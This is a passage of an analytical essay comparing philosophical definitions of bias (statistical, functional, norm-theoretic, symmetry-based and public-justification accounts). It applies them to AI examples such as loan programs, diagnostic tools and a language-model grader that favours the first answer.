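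The primer is less reliable on how the senses are related. Emory and Grossman write that discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. The supervisors' ratings fit this rule because the primer counts faulty labels as a statistical problem. But the tool might instead predict who will still be at the company in five years. If women leave sooner because managers harass them, the records and the predictions could both be accurate, and rejecting women on that basis would still be discriminatory. A judge who accepted the rule might dismiss the case once the company proved its predictions were accurate.

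### Replacing the word or changing its value

Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that "bias" basically means either "inaccurate" or "undesirable". Better data and models can deal with inaccuracy, but a program can also reproduce an injustice accurately. Zajko thinks that calling this a bias identifies something unwanted without specifying what anyone wants instead. For example, a lender that targets poor people with ruinous loans could remove the bias by targeting everyone. A program that sorts faces into male and female could become equally accurate for men and women and still have no category for anyone who is neither.

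Zajko prefers to discuss inequality, social structures and power, including who benefits as well as who loses. This vocabulary is better for asking whether a lender should be making such loans at all. It is less useful for finding a fault in a particular model, because knowing that lenders have power over borrowers doesn't reveal whether a model overestimates Black borrowers' risk. People who use the word "inequality" also need a standard of equality to judge by. Zajko distinguishes an equal chance to compete from measures that address the disadvantages people bring to the competition, and two people can agree on the size of a gap but disagree about which kind of equality matters.

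"Discrimination" is more precise than "bias", and courts have decades of experience with it. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026. But "discrimination" doesn't fit a grading model that gives higher scores to whichever answer comes first, or a chatbot whose answers lean towards one political party.

Ghosh and Wilson want researchers to keep "harm" separate from "bias", since a model that puts older people first for flu jabs has an age bias that does good. This distinction is sensible, and it shows why one word can't replace the other. A system that fails at random can harm people without being biased, and the surname rule in Stinson's exam hall produced a strong ethnic pattern without disadvantaging anyone.

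In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) proposes keeping the word "bias" but no longer treating bias as a fault. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer held that people always understand things through assumptions they already have. Lockwood applies this to AI and concludes that every system interprets the world from some position, so no system can be neutral. On this view, condemning human trafficking is also a bias, but one that a system should have. Lockwood argues that developers should make a system's position visible, let affected people challenge it, and add perspectives instead of trying to remove bias.

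One of Lockwood's cases is dengue forecasting. Models commonly rely on official data, although social media often give earlier signs of an outbreak. Developers would first ask whose knowledge a model leaves out, then work with health workers and local organisations to tell useful reports from rumours, and afterwards keep comparing the forecasts with what happened. This could well improve the model, but the comparison relies on an ordinary standard of accuracy, namely whether the forecasts match actual outbreaks.

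The same is true of another of Lockwood's examples, diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed women with liver disease at twice the rate of men. The tools were wrong about who was ill, so their bias isn't just a position to discuss. Adding perspectives also doesn't cancel an error that every source shares, such as underreporting of cases in poor districts. Lockwood's approach works better where no fact settles the question, such as whether to write "undocumented immigrant" or "illegal alien". Lockwood acknowledges that even then it takes time and money that small organisations may not have, and that the perspectives will conflict.

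One reason to keep "bias" in its ordinary range of uses is that people often notice a pattern before they know whether it is unjust, unlawful or harmful. An auditor who finds that a tool consistently advances women at 80% of the men's rate can report a bias in selection rates and then compare the candidates' qualifications. Calling it "discrimination" would be premature, and "difference" could also describe a chance result in a single month. The auditor has to say what the rates are being compared with, or readers may take the report as an accusation. The same explanation would be needed with "unequal" or "unwanted", since neither word specifies the comparison.

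## Philosophical accounts that try to unify the senses

Some philosophers want to keep the word "bias" and make it more exact, so that a statistician, a psychologist and a lawyer can tell what their uses of it have in common. Kelly and Johnson both describe this as explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a loose concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose better. One of Carnap's examples was "fish", which people once used for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because animals with gills and cold blood have far more in common with one another than with a whale.

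Carnap wanted the new concept in an explication to be exact, simple and, above all, fruitful, but only roughly similar to the old one. A counterexample from ordinary speech therefore does less damage to an explication than to a dictionary definition. Sailors called whales fish, for example, but that could not refute the zoologists' narrower concept. Such a counterexample can still do some damage, since a concept of fish that left out herring would be too different from the old one to replace it.

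Johnson also wants the concept of bias to serve a purpose outside science, which is to help people recognise and fight subtle kinds of injustice. A definition that suits research on vision may not suit that purpose. Muhammad Ali Khalidi and Joshua Mugg doubt that biases form a natural category in human thinking, because biases don't share a causal process. Johnson instead looks for unity in the role that biases play. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch also work by different mechanisms, but a single word for things that tell the time is still useful.

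### Deviation from a standard

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* gives the broadest of the definitions, treating bias as deviation from a standard. The same system can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Suppose a program allocates healthcare, and its decisions affect who is healthy in future. Training it on accurate records might lead it to preserve an unjust situation, so its developers could deliberately train it on data that show the distribution they want. Danks and London would call the program statistically biased but morally unbiased.

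When ethnicity predicts an outcome but should not count, any program must depart either from a moral or legal norm or from the best statistical estimate. Danks and London remark that it is then unclear what "unbiased" means.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, object that the definition is too broad. It would make every crime a bias, since every crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour. An athlete who fails to meet the standard for joining a team would also have given a biased performance, even if only 2% of those who try out get in.

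Adding the word "systematic" doesn't solve this. A burglar who breaks into a house every Friday deviates systematically from the law, and a high jumper who always falls 10 cm short of the qualifying height deviates systematically from that standard, but people wouldn't call either of them biased. They would start to call the burglar biased if he robbed only immigrants. He was breaking the law all along, so their judgement depends on a comparison between his victims.

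Danks and London could accept the odd results about burglars, since their definition still requires people to name a standard. The definition is less useful for distinguishing a biased program from one that is merely bad at its task. This distinction matters in practice because an engineer can correct a bias by shifting the results in the opposite direction, while a program that errs in all directions has to get better at the task.

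### Whatever settles an open inference

The functional account starts from what biases do. Antony borrows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that any finite body of evidence is consistent with infinitely many hypotheses. People nevertheless learn a great deal. Children master the grammar of their language by about age four, mostly from hearing others talk, although what they hear is compatible with many other grammars. Noam Chomsky concluded that they must be born with something that rules out most of those grammars. Antony calls such constraints biases and thinks nobody could know much without them.

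Johnson roughly defines biases as assumptions that don't come from the evidence and that systematically reduce the possible conclusions to a manageable number. On this account, "bias exists anywhere induction does". The definition is very close to Tom Mitchell's idea of inductive bias, which Johnson names as perhaps its nearest forerunner, but it also covers eyes, minds and whole scientific communities.

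Her main example is from vision. A circle that is pale at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and the same circle upside down looks like a dent. The same pattern of light would reach the eye if the bump were a dent lit from below, or if both circles were flat patches of grey ink, as they are on a printed page. The visual system interprets them as a bump and a dent because it works as if light came from above, as sunlight normally does. The opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea animal that lived by light from cracks in the seabed.

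People can't find this assumption by examining their own thoughts, and learned about it from vision science. Johnson thinks many social biases are similar. She compares them to the habits of a chess player who considers each move separately and is baffled when an opponent complains that the player always brings her queen out early.

*The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (Johnson, 2024) gives three conditions for a social bias. The bias must be a response to underdetermination, its input must identify someone as a member of a social group, and its output must be a trait stereotypical of that group. The paper's example is a bias that goes from "this is a man" to "this person is dangerous".

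Different processes can lead from that input to that output. One person may assume that all men share an inner nature that makes them violent. Such assumptions begin early. In a study by Marianne Taylor and colleagues, children aged 5 to 10 who heard about a baby boy who went to live on an island of girls and women still tended to predict that he would grow up to like what boys stereotypically like. Another person may have no theory about men but have seen so many armed men in films that a phone in a man's hand looks like a gun. Correcting one of these biases can leave the other intact. Johnson suggests that argument may help the first person, while the second needs to see many examples that don't fit the stereotype.

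### Good biases and bad ones

If biases are necessary for knowledge, it is harder to say what is wrong with the bad ones. Antony calls this the Bias Paradox. Feminist philosophers had criticised the ideal of impartiality, arguing that everyone's knowledge depends on their position in the world. They had also criticised male scholars for being partial. But if nobody can be impartial, it is not obvious what those scholars did wrong.

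Antony argues that a bad bias is a good one used in the wrong setting. Looking for a hidden nature behind appearances works well for tigers, whose shared biology explains their stripes, but badly for social groups. On this view, people should judge a bias by whether it tends to lead to the truth where they use it.

Johnson thinks this is a good start but incomplete. Suppose men commit most of the assaults in some town. The person who believes in a violent male nature and the person who has only absorbed the statistics might then predict danger equally well. Johnson would still fault the first, because that person's prediction depends on an inner nature that doesn't exist.

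Some well-known biases are hard to fit into the account. One is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. When a doctor who has diagnosed flu dismisses three clear signs of pneumonia, the evidence now favours pneumonia, so the doctor isn't choosing between two conclusions that fit it equally well. Johnson, who credits Kelly with raising this worry, answers that such habits may have evolved from abilities that do deal with underdetermination. She admits that it is hard to say which problem each habit evolved to solve. Her answer also changes the account, because a bias would no longer have to settle an open question as long as it evolved from an ability that did.

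Antony's own example of a bent coin doesn't fit either, because the coin has a tendency but draws no conclusions from evidence. An explication can leave coins out, but it then unifies only the biases of things that learn or perceive, not of everything people call biased.

Waters and Honenberger worry that people will dismiss complaints about harmful systems on the grounds that bias is inevitable and often good. But no particular bias is inevitable, and complaints are usually about a particular bias.

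### Departure from a genuine norm

Kelly begins with bias in the critical sense, meaning bias as a fault. His norm-theoretic account defines it as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm can be moral, such as treating people with respect, or it can concern evidence, such as believing what the evidence supports. The word "genuine" excludes rules that are merely in force. A bus driver who always ignored a rule that Black passengers must sit at the back would depart from it systematically, but this would not show bias, because nobody ought to follow that rule.

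The account explains why "biased" sounds like an accusation, and why people who disagree about the right norms also disagree about who is biased. It applies to processes and outcomes as well as people, and a process can be biased when its outcome is not, or the reverse. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) gives two examples. A survey of one city is a biased way to learn about the United States, but its results will be unbiased if the city happens to match the country perfectly. If ChatGPT writes a random description of a philosopher's work, the process may be unbiased even though the description greatly exaggerates the philosopher's importance.

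Kelly also discusses cases that seem to refute the account. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", or who makes the same mistake in every long division, departs from a standard of correctness every time but doesn't seem biased. Kelly replies that he is offering an explication, which may differ from ordinary usage at the margins.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doesn't think the problem is marginal. Some people regularly reason that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it has rained. This is a fallacy, since someone may have washed the street, but calling these people biased would greatly change what the word means. Kelly can't easily deny that logic is a genuine norm, because people do criticise bad arguments. The reviewer also objects to treating truth itself as a norm. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were systematically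 wrong, but they were following the evidence they had.

The long-division case is less clear than it looks. Someone who always drops the remainder says that 17 divided by 5 is 3, and every such error makes the answer too small. A statistician would call those answers biased, but not if the mistake made answers too large as often as too small. Both mistakes break the rules of arithmetic equally systematically, so something else must explain why the statistician calls only one of them biased.

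Useful biases raise the opposite problem. Assuming that light comes from above usually leads to the truth, so it is hard to see which norm the assumption violates. Kelly answers that useful biases are biases only in the non-pejorative sense, so they are not counterexamples to an account of the pejorative sense. If Berker is right to doubt that there is a non-pejorative sense, Kelly has to either deny that the assumption about light is a bias or find a norm that it violates.

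### Breach of a symmetry

According to Kelly, good and bad biases both break a symmetry standard, which requires that two things be treated alike. A bent coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, and an admissions office that prefers men to equally qualified women breaks the symmetry between applicants. Waters and Honenberger adopt this idea for AI and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard".

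This account fits several of the earlier cases. Robbing only immigrants treats potential victims asymmetrically, while burglary as such doesn't. Dropping remainders makes all the errors fall on one side. Saying "girdle" for "Gödel" doesn't favour anyone, but a newsreader who took care over English names and mispronounced all the foreign ones would seem biased. The account also allows for people who are unbiased and still behave badly, such as the football coach Vince Lombardi, who, according to one of his players, treated everybody the same, like dogs.

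Kelly doesn't think every symmetry standard is a good one. His example is Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves halfway between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey ought to treat like cases differently and eat. If it always went left, it would have a bias, but a harmless one that kept it alive.

It is less clear whether every difference now counts as a bias. Waters and Honenberger write that people can describe any asymmetry as a bias of some kind. Taken literally, this would make a map of Chile biased because it is longer than it is wide. Their formal definition is narrower, because it requires a standard that is relevant in the context, and there is no such standard for the country's proportions.

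The remaining question is when a standard is relevant. Suppose a rejected applicant complains that a hiring tool favours people who can do the job over people who can't. If a standard is relevant whenever somebody applies it, the tool is biased, although this bias is no cause for concern. If a standard is relevant only when there is good reason to apply it, the complaint fails, but the definition, which was meant to be neutral, then depends on a value judgement. Waters and Honenberger seem to prefer the first reading, since they describe giving more medical care to people at higher risk as a bias that a health system should want.

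Their definition should also include the word "systematic". If a fair coin lands heads 53 times in 100 throws, the results are asymmetrical, but the coin has no bias.

### Error, unfairness and faulty process

Because so many harmless things are biased by this definition, the more important question is whether a bias is acceptable. Waters and Honenberger propose three grounds for objecting to a bias. It may make part of a system less accurate about something it is supposed to represent. It may lead to an unfair distribution of resources, among which they count attention and portrayal. Or it may depart from a valid ideal for how to reach a conclusion, such as the rules of logic or probability.

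A bias can be objectionable on more than one ground. In one of their examples, a charity promises to rank requests for emergency food by severity of need and then by distance from its stores. A review finds that it put requests from certain places at the bottom of the list, however severe the need. The charity broke its own procedure and arguably treated the people in those places unfairly. In another, a model of shoppers' preferences learns from data that misrepresent how women behave. The model's picture of women is wrong, and its lower accuracy for them is also unfair.

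Waters and Honenberger compare bias to the transfer of property. Gifts, purchases and taxes are legitimate transfers, while theft, embezzlement and extortion are not. Nobody would propose to abolish all transfers. A prosecutor has to specify the offence, even if one act was both theft and extortion.

The three grounds make a useful checklist and sort the research fairly well. Statisticians mostly worry about error, writers on race and gender about unfairness, and psychologists who study cognitive bias about process. But people still disagree about what is unfair, whereas the law defines theft and extortion in detail. Waters and Honenberger acknowledge that the grounds don't settle a case by themselves. Following John Rawls, they allow that even an unfair inequality may be acceptable if the worst off also benefit and no fairer system is feasible.

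### Definitions that presuppose a view of justice

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* asks who may impose a definition of fairness on others when people disagree about it. When a regulator or campaigner calls an algorithm biased, they are normally demanding that somebody fix it, stop using it or compensate its victims. The paper argues that people exercising power over others may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and care enough about morality.

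The paper argues that common definitions of algorithmic bias fail this test because they presuppose that inequality is unjust in itself. Its main example is a program that screens for serious diabetic eye disease. Among people who attend screening, trained people detect 90% of cases, while the program detects 97% in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. For every 1,000 screened patients with the disease in each group, trained people would miss 100, while the program would miss 30 in M and none in the other group.

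Everyone is better off with the program, but there is a gap between the groups. A strict egalitarian would forbid the program. A moderate one would count the gap against it, even if the extra diagnoses matter more. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might accept the gap, because members of M gain too. People who only want everyone to get adequate health care, or only object to force and deception, may find nothing wrong. If even one of these last two views is reasonable, a regulator shouldn't call the program biased.

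The result changes if the program detects only 89% of the cases in M. Doctors who used it on everyone would then give members of M worse care than before. This is unjust on every view of justice in the paper, including the libertarian one, because patients legitimately expect the normal standard of care, and a doctor who provides less without telling them deceives them.

The paper also challenges the assumption that contributing to an unjust situation is always wrong. Suppose that some of Taylor Swift's success is due to advantages that society unjustly gives to people who are white, straight and conventionally good-looking. Each ticket she sells then adds to an unjust inequality, but it is hard to believe that selling it is wrong.

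The same could be true of the eye program. Suppose members of M make up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of the patients referred to specialists, mainly because many of them do precarious work and can't take time off for screening. The program raises their referrals by about 8% and everyone else's by about 11%, so their share drops to 7.1%, even though more of them get treatment. This makes an unjust disparity slightly worse. One can reasonably think that fixing discrimination at work is not the job of a diagnostic tool or the doctor who uses it.

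The paper therefore proposes three conditions for calling an algorithm biased against a group. The algorithm must be less accurate for that group than for others. Its use must be unjust by even the most permissive reasonable standard. And nobody could reasonably deny that the injustice happened because the algorithm's users shirked their responsibilities.

This definition would stop people from presenting a contested political view as a technical finding. But it favours whichever reasonable theory demands least, which tends to suit those who benefit from things as they are. People also dispute the requirement of public justification, apparently reasonably, so it may fail its own test. And a lot depends on which views count as reasonable. The paper rejects versions of libertarianism that see nothing wrong in private racial discrimination, partly because of what they imply and partly because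 their supporters have argued for them so little. Someone with different moral views might draw that line elsewhere.

Applying the first condition also requires deciding what the algorithm should predict accurately. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was about equally accurate for Black and white patients when judged against their costs, but not when judged against their health. It could meet the condition only if health was the right thing to predict.

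The paper limits its claim to situations that involve power. A philosopher in a seminar can use a broader definition, and so can a chief executive deciding that her own company's program is too biased to sell, because neither is imposing anything on others.

### Four cases

Applying the accounts to the same four examples makes them easier to compare. The first is the halved sample mean, a simple shrinkage estimator, which pulls results towards a chosen value to reduce the total error. The second is Dr. R, who looks only at test scores. The third is a loan program from the public-justification paper. The program correctly predicts who will repay. It approves fewer members of an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, which are worse for the minority because of discrimination. The fourth is a language model that grades pairs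 of answers and favours whichever comes first.

| Account | Halved sample mean | Dr. R | Accurate loan program | Grader that favours the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from a standard | Biased, compared with the true value | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Biased |
| Functional | Biased, usefully | Biased, if unequal preparation explains the scores | Biased | Clearly biased only when the answers are equally good |
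| Norm-theoretic (critical sense) | Not biased, if the norm is to keep errors small | Depends on which norms are genuine | Depends on which moral norms are genuine | Biased |
| Symmetry | Biased, because errors lean one way | Biased between the sexes, not between equal scores | Biased between groups, not between equal risks | Biased |
| Publicly justifiable | Not biased | Biased only if all three conditions hold | Not biased | Not biased, as no group is wronged |

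The halved mean shows how much the norm-theoretic account depends on the choice of norm. Halving always violates the norm that estimates should be right on average. But if the norm is that estimates should be as close to the truth as possible, a team that halves its result may follow it better than a team that doesn't. Waters and Honenberger call the benefit of such a bias merely instrumental, because a method with the same low variance and less bias would be even better.

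Dr. R's case is harder, and the verdict can depend on whether the same score means the same thing for women and men. Suppose that women who score 60 do as well in graduate school as men who score 65, because fewer of the women could afford coaching for the test. Dr. R is then misreading the evidence by treating every 60 alike, which violates an ordinary norm of good reasoning. But if poorer schooling has left women who score 60 no better prepared than men who score 60, Dr. R is reading the scores correctly, and the evaluation could be biased only if it violates a moral norm.

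Dr. R is also a problem for Johnson's three conditions, one of which requires the input to identify somebody's social group, because Dr. R avoids that information. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* describes social biases more loosely, as processes that mimic inferences from group membership. Dr. R's rule could mimic such inferences, because the scores differ between men and women for social reasons. The looser wording fits AI better because programs often don't receive the group as an input.

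On every account that doesn't give a simple yes or no, whether the loan program is biased depends on what one compares. The program treats equally risky applicants equally but the two ethnic groups unequally. Waters and Honenberger advise separating description from decisions. They think a model should describe the world's inequality accurately, but people should prevent that inequality from leading to unfair decisions. The bank's forecasts could therefore be accurate even if its policy of lending only to the safest applicants was unfair. This seems right, although it doesn't settle how much risk the bank should take for the sake of fairness.

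The grading model is the hardest case for the functional account, although almost everyone would call the model biased. When two answers are equally good, a preference for the first one breaks a tie, as the account requires. But if the second answer is plainly better and the model still picks the first 30% of the time, there is no tie to break, so the account leaves the case out. The public-justification definition leaves it out too, but that is less of a failing, since the definition is meant to decide when people may accuse an algorithm of wronging a group.

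### Whether two of the accounts complete each other

Johnson claims that the functional and norm-theoretic accounts each supply what the other lacks. The functional account explains what all biases have in common but not what separates the bad ones from the good. Kelly's norm-theoretic account explains what is wrong with the bad ones but needs something to connect them to the good ones, and for this he appeals to symmetry. Johnson argues that symmetry is just another case of underdetermination. The donkey's evidence doesn't favour either bale of hay, so always going left both breaches symmetry and settles an open choice. On her view, the two accounts converge on the idea that biases arise when it is impossible to stay neutral.

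Part of this argument works. Whatever settles an underdetermined inference has to favour one possibility over others that fit the evidence equally well, so it always breaks a symmetry between them. For instance, the assumption that light comes from above favours one direction of light over another.

The other half doesn't follow, because people often break a symmetry when they could easily stay neutral. Suppose a lecturer marks two identical essays and gives 70 to the one with a man's name on it and 62 to the one with a woman's. Unlike the donkey, which had to choose between the bales, the lecturer could have treated both essays the same. It was also clear how they compared, since identical essays deserve identical marks. The lecturer may well have been unsure what mark an essay like this should get, but that uncertainty applied equally to both. This is an ordinary case of bias, and underdetermination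 doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

A defender of Johnson's view could say that the name influenced how the lecturer decided what the essay left open, such as whether an awkward sentence was careless or profound. That may be what happens psychologically, and it would explain why people who believe in equality still mark unfairly. But it is a claim about what caused the lecturer's bias, and the marks would be just as biased if the lecturer had subtracted 8 points out of spite.

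Kelly doesn't accept the merger and argues in his reply, *In Defense of Bias*, that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. Confirmation bias and the lecturer's marks both support his argument.

A more modest division of labour could still work. Researchers could use the functional account to study how people and machines get from limited evidence to conclusions, and use norms to criticise some of the results. They would have to accept that the two accounts cover overlapping sets of cases. The assumption about light would fall only under the functional account and the spiteful lecturer only under the norm-based one, while MatGPT's rejection of Mary could fall under both.

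They would also need to know which norms apply to things that aren't people, which Johnson lists as a task for future research. A norm of believing what the evidence supports makes little sense for a loan program if the program has no beliefs. Johnson mentions the philosopher Tyler Burge's broader idea of norms as standards for success in fulfilling a function, purpose or goal. This idea suits the grading model, whose purpose is to pick the better answer. But like the ISO/IEC idea of unwanted bias, it gives no grounds for criticising a program whose purpose is to keep women out.
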